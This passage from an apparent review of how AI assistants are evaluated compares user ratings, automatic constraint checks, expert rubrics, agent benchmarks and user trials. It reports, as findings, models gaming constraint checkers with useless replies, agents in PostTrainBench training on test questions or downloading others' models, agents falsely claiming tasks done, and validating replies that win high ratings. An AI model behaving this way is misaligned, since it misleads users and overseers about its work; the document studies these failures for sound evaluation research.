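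The results were more mixed when a conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, but ratings were far below average when users had acted against their values or accepted a judgment that wasn't their own. Some who had sent messages written by Claude said things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues often identified these cases by such expressions of regret, so the low ratings are partly a result of the method. Still, the contrast suggests that users give lower ratings when they notice harm, and a person who has come to believe something false usually hasn't noticed.

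The study doesn't show that validation caused the high ratings. The sample includes only people who chose to give a rating, and those who confide in Claude may like it more than other users do. The team also couldn't see how the same people would have rated a reply that challenged them more.

A related test suggests that reward models can have the same preference. On 360 prompts chosen to invite disempowering replies, a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the disempowering ones higher.

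### Thumbs, session length and retention

Users usually give a thumbs-up before they have had time to act on the advice. If a chat model tells a student that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the student may give a thumbs-up immediately and discover the mistake only after getting the question wrong on a quiz.

Session length, measured in time or messages, is hard to interpret. If one assistant helps a user fix a printer in two messages and another takes nine because its first three suggestions fail, the worse assistant has the longer session. But a long session can also be a good language lesson, so a company can't tell much from a rise or fall in session length unless it knows what users were trying to do.

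Retention, the share of users who come back after a given period, is a more plausible measure of benefit because people have time to discover bad answers and leave. It still misses errors that users never discover, and people may return out of habit or because an assistant has stored their history. Sharma and colleagues describe users who consulted Claude compulsively, across 40 to more than 300 exchanges, on matters as small as whether to shower or eat first. These users would probably score very high on both session length and retention.

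OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction should help with advice that people come to regret, but it would help less with false beliefs. In Anthropic's study, most users who had acted on a distorted belief still held it, and they might well have reported being satisfied months later.

These signals come from real people with tasks of their own, in numbers that no panel of testers can match. They also help companies detect problems. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback was among the signals that exposed the GPT-4o problem within days. Good thumbs and retention figures show that people liked a new version and kept using it, but to show that it helped them, a company needs to know whether it solved their problems, such as whether a user's printer worked afterward.

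## Direct measures of task success and how proxy scores compare with them

Researchers measure task success directly in three main ways. They write programs that check whether a reply meets stated constraints, they have experts write a rubric for each request, or they give an agent a job and inspect the result. (The next section covers trials that measure how well people do with an assistant's help.)

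Direct measures can be wrong too. Each leaves out part of what users want, and a developer who trains for one can raise the score while making the model worse. So when a proxy and a direct measure disagree, the direct measure may be the one at fault.

### Constraints checked by a program

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts that each contain at least one of 25 types of instruction a short program can verify. In one prompt, a user asks who built the first artificial ice rink, where and when, and wants the answer in fewer than 487 words. The example reply gives John Gamgee, London and 1876. The program passes this reply because it is short enough, and it would also pass an equally short reply that named the wrong person.

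In 2023, GPT-4 followed every checked instruction in 76.9% of the prompts. A friendly opening such as "Sure, here it is:" could lower a model's score because it breaks some format rules. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a looser score, which also passes a reply if it complies after removing the first line, the last line, the bold and italic markers, or some combination of these. GPT-4's score rose to 79.3% on this measure, though it can also pass a reply that exceeds a word limit if removing the first line brings it under the limit.

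By 2025, even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues argued in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) that most models had overfitted to the 25 types of constraint. Their test, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. The drop is consistent with overfitting, but they also chose the new constraints to be challenging, so the drop doesn't show how much of the earlier success came from training for the test.

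The newest successor spreads constraints over a conversation. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, built 1,245 program-checked tasks in which a user sends between four and ten messages and the final reply must meet every constraint stated along the way. They kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it at least once in eight attempts. The best of the 14 models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%. (Newer models, such as Gemini 4, were not among the 14.)

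The average pass rate fell from 33.4% for tasks with one constraint to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Stating a constraint in the first message rather than the last made no detectable difference. The models apparently retained the constraints but couldn't satisfy them all at once. These failures wouldn't affect the Instruction Following Score, which measures only tone.

### Replies that meet the constraint and ignore the request

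A program that checks constraints can give full marks to a useless reply. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) report that LLM judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's reply to one request 9.33 out of 10. When the user also required exactly five numbers in the reply, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The program passed this reply, but the judges gave it 2.00.

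Among the leading models that Yoon and colleagues tested, those that met more of IFBench's constraints tended to give answers that the judges rated worse. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis nonetheless used only IFBench's constraint score to measure instruction following.

Training models to pass automatic constraint checks can make their replies worse overall. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a version of Tülu 3 8B with rewards from constraint-checking programs, and its score on IFBench, a test of constraint following, rose from 25.5% to 44.6%. Its score on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares whole replies, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. When Yoon and colleagues applied this kind of training to five model configurations, average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but the average quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. In both studies, the judgments of overall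 quality, though only a proxy, showed a decline that the direct constraint checks missed.

Some loss of quality may be unavoidable when a reply has to meet a constraint. A recipe in which no word appears twice will be a poor recipe, and the judges' instructions gave credit for depth and creativity. But Yoon and colleagues also found a way to gain some compliance without the loss. Their method, CaLIF, starts with two replies from the model before training, one written with the constraint and one without. It calculates the probability that the original model assigns to each as a response to the request alone. During training, a reply that meets a constraint gets a bonus if its probability falls between those two values. A reply above the upper value gets no bonus, because repetitive text can also be highly probable. With this reward, constraint satisfaction rose to 34.6% and quality stayed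 at 4.59. The gain in compliance was less than half as large, which suggests that some of the original gain came from making the answers worse.

A test can also make the constraint depend on the right answer. Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Abilities of Language Models Using Knowledge Tasks*, added instructions to existing multiple-choice questions, such as printing the correct option backwards. For the capital of Australia, the only passing reply would be "arrebnaC". A model that wrote "yendyS" would have followed the instruction but chosen the wrong city, while "Canberra" would be the right city printed without reversing it. A program can tell these errors apart without an LLM judge. Even the largest models of 2024 made mistakes on these simple instructions. The drawback is that the test achieves this certainty by using unusual requests, since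 few users want their answers backwards.

For some instructions, the text of a reply can't show whether the model complied. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of telling a model to read each file individually. A model that skimmed half the files could produce the same report as one that read each file individually, and only a record of its actions would show the difference.

### Rubrics written by experts

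Programs are also poor at checking the instructions people most often give. Surge AI (2025), a company that supplies training data, mocks an IFEval prompt that asks for a research proposal on language, written without commas or the letter "c", which rules out "communication" and "lexical". It argues that a script can't verify that a tone is professional or that the restaurants in a list suit a vegetarian.

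Surge AI worked with Meta on an alternative, *AdvancedIF* (2025), in which human experts wrote both the prompts and the criteria for judging replies. According to *LIFT* (2026), which compares recent tests of this kind, *AdvancedIF* has 1,645 prompts with an average of 6 to 10 criteria each.

In one conversation, a user is planning a weekend in Florida, with a Friday dinner 40 minutes' drive from the hotel. Over the next three messages, the user mentions being pregnant, asks for a massage, moves a museum visit to late Saturday afternoon, corrects the dinner time from 6:00 to 6:15 and asks to be back at the hotel by 8:00. The plan must therefore have them leave dinner by 7:20. A rubric could check the plan with yes-or-no questions, such as whether it leaves enough time for the drive and whether it still includes the massage. An itinerary that had them leaving dinner at 8:00 would fail the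 first question, even if it was cheerful and well formatted and a hurried reader liked it.

OpenAI's 2025 HealthBench uses the same approach for conversations about health, with criteria written by doctors. Such tests take up experts' time, and *LIFT* points out that this dependence on experts makes them hard to enlarge or adapt to new fields. A 2026 test with 10 to 40 criteria per prompt has only 75 public prompts.

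GDPval, also from OpenAI, consists of realistic work assignments from many occupations. Professionals in the field compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. This is still a pairwise vote, but the voters know the job and can spot errors that the public would miss. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* adapts the assignments for agents with access to the web and a command line, and reports Elo scores. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 led with 1,777 points and Claude Opus 4.7 had 1,753, so GPT-5.5 would be expected to win about 53% of comparisons between the two. Elo scores measure how models compare with each other, but not whether an employer could use their work.

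A language model usually applies the rubric, which is another source of error. For AdvancedIF, Meta trained a model specifically for this task. Its agreement with human graders was 0.728 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. That is 41% higher than an ordinary prompted model's score but still leaves plenty of room for error. The figure comes from Surge AI, which supplied the data and benefits from demand for expert rubrics.

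Besides its program-checked tasks, Xu and colleagues' ComplexIF has 1,471 tasks with rubrics that cover matters such as tone and audience. When three LLM judges scored the same replies, a model's score varied by an average of 7.1 percentage points depending on the judge. The judges often disagreed about individual criteria, with kappas of 0.53 to 0.64, but ranked the models almost identically. So rubric scores can usually be compared, but only if the same judge gave them.

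A shared bias could still affect all three judges. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the rubric tasks, but it had also written the later user messages and the criteria, and helped to judge the replies. The other judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, which makes simple favouritism in judging unlikely, but Opus still had an advantage because the team kept only tasks it had already solved.

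### Jobs checked by their end state

Evaluators can check the result of an agent's work because an agent acts as well as writes. The best-known test is τ-bench (2024), in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Suppose a customer wants to move a flight from Tuesday to Wednesday. The agent looks up the booking, checks the airline's rules, charges any fee and changes the record. A program then compares the database with the one a correct agent would have left. The agent's tone doesn't affect this comparison, so an agent that books Thursday fails even if it apologizes. τ²-bench (2025), a successor, lets the simulated customer act too, for example by changing a setting on a phone.

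The check tests the final database strictly but can miss almost everything else. If the customer's ticket can't be changed, the correct final database is identical to the original, so an agent that crashes at the first message still leaves the correct end state. The database also doesn't show whether the agent gave a truthful reason for refusing. A good test has to check what the agent told the customer as well as the database, and include enough tasks that require changing the database.

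Some newer tests use tasks that take professionals real effort. In Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA*, which uses data developed by IBM, an agent investigates a failure in a system of connected programs. It reads logs, traces how the parts depend on each other and names the ones that caused the failure. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 47%. Naming the right parts is strong evidence of a useful diagnosis, although an agent could occasionally guess them.

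Capable agents can also find shortcuts that the test's designers didn't intend. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from PostTrainBench, a test in which an agent trains a small base model to do well on a named benchmark. Some agents trained the model on the test questions, and others downloaded a model that someone else had tuned. Both shortcuts produced a model with a high score, which looked like success. To rule out such shortcuts, evaluators have to check how the agent reached the result, which takes more work than checking the result alone.

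### Success on one try and success every time

Most direct measures report how often a model succeeds on a single try. A business that wants to automate a task also needs to know whether the model will succeed every time. The τ-bench team proposed a measure for this, written pass^k, which is the chance that k tries at the same task all succeed. If a model has succeeded in c of n recorded tries, the estimate is

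pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from n. A model that succeeds in five of six tries has a single-try score of 83%. Of the 15 ways to choose four of those tries, only five avoid the failure, so its pass^4 is 33%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 questions that are easy for people. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones in the foreground without steam. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four variants right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

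The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try, but averaged 85.8% on the strict score, which requires all 16 answers to be right. A small gap on one try could become a large one on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on one try and by 29.4 on the strict score.

Some decline is inevitable when a model must succeed 16 times. A model with an independent 97% chance on every try would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their failures clustered. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, each of which fails one group of variants without affecting the others. The other half came from questions that the model sometimes got right. A test with only one try per question can't distinguish these two kinds of failure.

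The failure rates don't apply to ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in reading images. Individual volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right, a lower score than the best models got on one try. Nobody tested whether the same person would get all 16 right, so the study shows that the models are inconsistent but not that people are more consistent.

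### How LLM judges weigh style against correctness

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared LLM judges' scores with direct measures of knowledge, safety and instruction following. They began with Arena-Hard-Auto, in which a judge compares each model's replies with those of an older GPT-4. They asked the judge to rate five qualities as well as give an overall verdict. The table shows how closely each rating followed the overall score across the models, averaged over four judges.

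| Quality, as rated by the judge | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The near-perfect correlation for style is weaker evidence that the judge favors style than it seems. Correctness also has a high correlation, and the same judge produced all the ratings, so it may have chosen a winner first and then given that reply a high mark for style.

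The team's second experiment is better evidence because it changed the answers. The researchers took those of the highest-scoring model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and altered them in one way at a time. Changing an important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. GPT-4o mini did the stylistic rewriting and was told not to change the facts.

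These figures show that a model could get something important wrong in every answer and lose only about an eighth of its score. Judges don't necessarily weigh tone seven times as heavily as truth, though, because the changes were not equally severe. One false statement leaves much of a long answer intact, whereas the researchers had asked for a sarcastic tone that was obnoxious throughout.

To measure task success directly, Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing tests with known answers into SOS-Bench, which has about 152,000 questions. They then compared three versions of Llama 3 8B before and after direct preference optimisation.

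| Instruction-tuning data | LLM judge's score | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judge's score rose in all three cases, more than doubling for two of the models, while knowledge fell in all three. Changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. Safety improved in every case, but only the Magpie model's gain was large. A developer who looked only at the judge's score would have seen a large improvement and missed the small loss of knowledge.

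The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that judges' preferences do not correlate with these concrete measures, but the paper's own comparison of established rankings is less clear. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. Arena's human votes correlated somewhat more strongly with them, at 0.65 and 0.68 respectively. With only eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so these figures can't establish a link or rule one out.

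### Human votes and benchmarks in RSI Arena

A study from October 2026 compared human votes with benchmarks for models that shared a starting point. Huang and colleagues gave ten AI agents, each powered by a different company's model, the same 30-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA and six days to turn it into a chat model. Visitors then compared the models by blind vote, as on Arena. The team also ran 20 benchmarks and measured each model's progress from the base model towards NVIDIA's own chat version:

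progress = 100 × (model's score − base score) / (NVIDIA chat score − base score)

Each model's overall progress was its median score on 12 of the benchmarks. The table shows how well various measures matched the ranking from the votes, before any correction for style.

| Measure | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| WildBench (chat requests, LLM judge) | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard (chat requests, LLM judge) | 0.85 |
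| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.82 |
| Median answer length | 0.78 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 0.77 |
| Overall benchmark progress | 0.73 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 0.10 |
| HMMT 2026 (competition mathematics) | −0.30 |

With ten models, correlations between about −0.65 and 0.65 could be due to chance, so the correlation of 0.73 is evidence that people preferred the more capable models. But answer length predicted the votes about as well as a dozen benchmarks did, and the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. The 0.95 correlation for WildBench shows that an LLM judge can substitute for human voters here, but both rate how helpful an answer seems, not whether it is correct.

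Answer length mattered for helpfulness as well as taste. The lowest-rated model, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, wrote fewer than 150 characters in 21% of its answers, which is too short for many requests. The benchmarks were also flawed in places. One model scored 2.3% on GPQA after leaving out the required final line in 1,504 of 1,584 answers, so its score reflects its formatting more than its knowledge of science.

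In the second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA's version in style-corrected human ratings. Changes in these ratings were not clearly related to changes in benchmark progress (correlation −0.19). The DeepSeek-trained model gained 172 points with voters but only 4 on benchmarks, while its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with voters but lost 18 on benchmarks, mostly because its answers stopped following the required format. Its score on a test of how much it helps with harmful requests also rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

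One agent wrongly concluded from the votes that length was "the only lever"; another model gained 98 points with answers of about the same length as before.

The correlation between benchmark progress and style-corrected human ratings also fell, from 0.72 in the first stage to 0.30 in the second. Goodhart's law may explain the drop, because the agents had by then trained on votes, but the second stage also had different voters, different questions and extra training time. With ten models, a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

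### Why a high correlation can fail between close rivals

A proxy can correlate strongly with ability across many models and still be almost useless for choosing between two similar ones. Suppose a model's vote score is its true ability plus a style effect unrelated to ability. Among all models, ability has a standard deviation of 100 points and the style effect one of 30. The correlation between score and ability is then

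100 / √(100² + 30²) = 0.96

If two models are 100 points apart in ability, the better one gets the higher proxy score 99% of the time. If they are 10 points apart, it does so only 59% of the time, because the difference between their style effects is usually larger than 10 points. The correlation also shrinks when the models compared are similar. It falls to 0.55 if their abilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, although the proxy is no worse.

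This may be part of the reason for the modest correlations in *Style Outweighs Substance*, which covered eight of the best models of 2024. It also applies when developers compare a model with its own next version. In RSI Arena's second stage, the median change in benchmark progress was only 2 points, so even voters who judged only ability would have had little difference to detect.

A high rank correlation can hide the same problem. If a proxy ranks ten models correctly except that it swaps first with second, third with fourth, fifth with sixth, and seventh with eighth, its rank correlation with the true order is still 0.95, the same as WildBench's, but the proxy ranks the wrong model first. Similarly, ComplexIF's rankings from program-checked tasks and rubric tasks had a correlation of 0.92, but Gemini 3.1 Pro led one and Claude Opus 4.6 led the other.

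Four of the top five models in Arena's November 2026 text ranking also took Humanity's First Exam. The last two columns show how often they got all 16 answers right.

| Model | Arena text score | All questions | Mathematics and rule-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 80.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 76.6% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 | 85.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 63.0% | 75.2% |

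Arena's scores imply that Carbon would win 53% of votes against Opus 5.5, so voters barely distinguish the two. On the exam, Opus 5.5 scores 17.5 percentage points lower than Carbon, and refusals explain 4.4 of those points. More than half of the exam's questions include images, which Arena's text ranking doesn't cover, but the gap is 22.3 points on the mathematics and rule-following questions, which are mostly text.

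The table doesn't show that Arena voters are wrong, because they may rarely ask questions like those on the exam, and Opus 5.5 may be better at things the exam leaves out. But voters normally see only one answer from each model to a given prompt, so they can't tell a model that would fail on the next try from one that wouldn't.

### Arena's measures for agents

Arena's agent ranking uses user signals such as file downloads and requests to try again. These are closer to task success than a vote on two replies, because they depend on what people do with the work. But they are still proxies. A user may download a spreadsheet with a wrong formula, or ask for another attempt because the instructions have changed.

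These signals can easily miss a model's false claim to have finished a task, one of the faults that Arena's October 2026 alignment ranking covers. Such a claim can raise every measure of approval until someone discovers that it is untrue. If an agent says that it has fixed a program and that all the tests pass, a satisfied user may not check. A ranking based on users' complaints would count only the false claims that people noticed, so someone has to run the tests to find the most convincing ones.

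## Trials in which people do tasks with an assistant

Most direct measures test a model on its own, but in ordinary use a person describes the problem, decides which parts of the answer to believe and acts on them. Trials with users measure what people achieve with an assistant. If the researchers also ask participants what they thought of the assistant, they can check whether it helped the participants who liked it.

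### Good answers that don't reach the user

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
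|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people who used a model did no better than the control group on either question.

A hypothetical calculation shows how users can get poor results from an accurate model. Suppose a model names the right condition 95% of the time when it has all the facts, users supply enough facts 70% of the time, and they pick out the right suggestion half the time. Users would then reach the right answer in 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 33%, of cases. Raising the model's accuracy from 95% to 100% would increase this only to 35%, while a model that always drew out the missing facts would increase it to 47.5%. Tests of the model alone, or of its replies in prepared conversations (as in HealthBench), may not measure the steps that depend on the user.

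An assistant's design can probably help with some of those steps. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial of chatbots that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The trial was offered to 5,960 adults in the United States and compared two versions that followed a structured plan with a control version that had only minimal instructions. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient, and rated safety similarly high for the structured and control versions. Users of the structured versions were also more likely to say they felt prepared and knew what to ask.

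Here users and experts favored the same assistants. But the users answered the survey right after the conversation, so it couldn't measure whether the appointments went better.

### Felt speed and measured speed

People can misjudge an assistant's value even in work they know well. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

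| Source of the figure | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

At these rates, a task that took 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, and the programmer would afterwards believe that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes.

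The programmers also reported the measured times themselves after each task, and screen recordings helped to check their reports. So they may have known roughly how long a task took, but they misjudged how long it would have taken in the other condition, which nobody experiences directly. A user who says that a chat model saved an hour is making the same kind of guess.

The slowdown may not apply to other settings. The programmers knew their large, mature projects well, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues cite earlier experiments with simpler, artificial tasks in which AI produced speedups of 21% and 56%. They also cite studies of real work that found gains of 14% to 51%, but those studies measured things like lines of code, which can increase without more work getting done. The METR trial avoided this problem by defining the tasks before randomly assigning them.

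METR (2026) then ran a second trial, starting in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers. AI reduced completion time by 18% for the ten who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the 47 newcomers (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase), but both intervals include zero.

METR nevertheless thinks that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, and that the trial understated the gain. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. The trial was therefore missing many of the people and tasks for which the gain might have been largest. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50,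 which can't have helped.)

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. That would cut the time for a task by 67%, far more than either estimate from the second trial. METR also asked how much more valuable the respondents' work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The answers about speed and value can reasonably differ, because a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard much faster than usual when the dashboard may not be worth much.

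Even the lower figures are open to doubt. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. The survey team also looked into seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. The team could see the finished work of only two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

Subtracting the 39-point error found in the first trial would not reliably correct the survey, though. That error came from 16 people using early 2025 tools, and nobody knows whether it has grown or shrunk since. The survey also has other problems, including a response rate of about 2% among people contacted by email.

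### What users expect from a model

Programmers in the METR trial expected AI to help, and afterward they still thought it had, though somewhat less than they had expected. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested the effect of expectations by varying them. Each of their 162 participants used one of six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. An introductory page gave the model's name, its release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the participants read an accurate page, a third read about a stronger model than the one they were using, and a third read about a weaker one.

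The participants worked with the model on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials. GPT-5 scored the results against a rubric. Participants rated the model's usefulness and intelligence before and after the session, and after each task they said whether it had met their expectations.

The descriptions affected people's opinions before they used the model. Those who had read about a stronger model rated its intelligence 5.46 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 for those who had read about a weaker one. The gap narrowed with use but did not close.

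Each step up in the actual model's capability raised the quality score of people's work by 0.44 standard deviations. The description of the model had no significant effect on the score, but it did change how people worked. On the initials task, people who thought they had a stronger model sent more messages, wrote shorter ones, and kept their final phrases closer to the model's wording.

Morabito and colleagues then looked at what went with a change of opinion during the session.

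| Possible predictor | Correlation with change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Correlation with change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Growth in the user's own confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither correlation with quality was statistically significant, though all the others were. This is good evidence that people's impressions were a poor guide to how well they had done, but weaker evidence that quality made no difference, because the scores were noisy. Human raters' scores for the same work correlated at only about 0.30, and GPT-5 agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with each other. If each score is true quality plus independent error, a score correlates with true quality at about √0.30, or 0.55, so a true correlation of 0.20 would be measured as 0.11. Averaging over three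 tasks should reduce this problem somewhat. Even a true correlation of 0.20 would be well below those for met expectations.

People also learned something about the model by using it. Those who had expected too much lowered their ratings and those who had expected too little raised them, but a single session was not enough to undo the effect of the introduction.

### Do expectations distort leaderboards?

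Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to public leaderboards, arguing that preference data from users measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself". But their participants knew, or thought they knew, which model they were using and rated it on its own, whereas Arena's voters compare two anonymous replies.

Anonymity removes most of the effect of voters' expectations. A voter who expects a lot from AI in general will judge both replies more harshly, which favors neither. Arena's voters became harder to please, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu found, but they still chose between models much as before.

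Expectations can still affect blind votes, because voters may recognize a model from its manner. Morabito and colleagues acknowledge that anonymity works only if voters can't do this. Arena found that users favored models from the company whose model they had just been chatting with, which could reflect loyalty or just a taste for a familiar style. These are reasons to look for a small bias in blind votes, but the experiment had no blind condition, so it can't be used to estimate the size of that bias.

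The argument is much stronger for satisfaction surveys, product reviews and ratings that people give to a model they chose by name. A launch that promises too much could lower those ratings even if the new model is better than the old one. Morabito and colleagues suggest hiding the model's identity or measuring expectations alongside the ratings. But OpenAI's A/B tests of a GPT-4o update it later withdrew showed that hiding the model's identity does not prevent flattery from affecting ratings.

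Leaderboards also help create expectations. The reasoning and creativity scores on the introductory pages came from Arena's rankings, so one group's blind votes shaped another group's opinions.

### When a friendly tone helps

*Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that a chatbot's tone can affect people's results as well as their opinions. Participants had to find an embassy on a map of an imaginary city. Of the 312 who got directions from a GPT-4.1 chatbot, about half had a friendly version and the rest a curt one. Another 158 had no chatbot and clicked through written directions.

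The friendly chatbot's users were more satisfied, averaging 101.9 on a scale from 19 to 133, compared with 95.9 for the curt chatbot's users. They also did better at the task itself, with 76% identifying the right building, compared with 62%. The confidence interval for that difference runs from 4 to 24 percentage points, so the benefit may have been small.

Tone may not fully explain the friendly version's better results. That version was also instructed to repeat the directions patiently if the user got confused and to make sure the user had understood. The curt version had no such instruction and was told not to suggest follow-up questions. Repeating directions is a form of help with the task, regardless of tone. Users of the two versions sent about the same number of messages, although Derner and colleagues suggest that friendliness kept people engaged for longer.

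The study also shows that satisfaction can be a poor measure of success. After the researchers controlled for tone and a few other factors, people who had found the embassy were not significantly more satisfied than those who hadn't. Nobody told participants whether they were right. Frequent chatbot users liked the conversation more than others did but were less likely to find the embassy.

The written directions beat both chatbots. Derner and colleagues think that having to ask questions and read the replies may have slowed people down. A simpler explanation, which may matter more, is that the two groups didn't get the same information. The map had several similar landmarks, and the written directions explained how to tell them apart, for example by noting that the correct castle had four towers, not two. The chatbots gave such details only to users who asked, and someone who didn't realize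 there were two castles had no reason to ask.

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) compares conversation with fixed text more closely. Participants corrected the predictions of a flawed statistical model with the help of either a conversational assistant or a fixed set of questions and answers. Their average error was 100.7 with the assistant and 97.9 with the questions and answers, compared with 120.6 for the model alone. The difference between the two groups was well within chance. The results give no sign that conversation helped, but they are preliminary and come from a small experiment, so they don't rule out a modest benefit.

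Warmth might matter more when a task takes weeks and depends on motivation. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three versions of an exercise coach on WhatsApp. One avoided empathy, one used GPT-4o's usual tone, and one followed a scheme based on how health professionals respond to patients' worries. Participants switched between the versions over six weeks.

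Many participants didn't notice the differences between the versions, and they often rated the one without empathy as the most engaging and useful. Yet their intention to follow the coach's advice, and their confidence that they could, rose faster with the most empathetic version than with the one without empathy. The difference in the rate of increase was about 0.011 points a day on a five-point scale, or just under half a point over six weeks.

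The results for exercise itself were inconclusive. People averaged 4,741 steps a day with the plain version, 5,217 with the ordinary one and 4,885 with the most empathetic one, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Only 13 of the 33 people who started the study were in the main analysis, mostly because 18 had dropped out. Half of the dropouts had last talked to the plain version and 17% to the most empathetic one. This may be a hint that empathy keeps people from dropping out, but the numbers are too small to establish it.

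These results are compatible with the experiments in which training models to be warm made them less accurate. Derner's chatbots had a fixed route to describe, so they had little opportunity to soften a correction or agree with a user's mistake out of friendliness.

### Support that feels good

That opportunity is much greater when users ask for emotional support. Suppose a user writes that a friend canceled dinner because she doesn't care about them. Replying "That must have hurt" comforts the user. Replying "She clearly doesn't value you" also sounds supportive, but it endorses an explanation that may be wrong.

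*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) separately measured how comforting replies were and how much they endorsed the user's view of events, using about 9,000 GPT-5.6 replies to Reddit posts. The model answered each post in three ways: with no assigned role, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Compared with no role, both roles made the replies more comforting, but the model endorsed the user's view more as a friend and less as a therapist.

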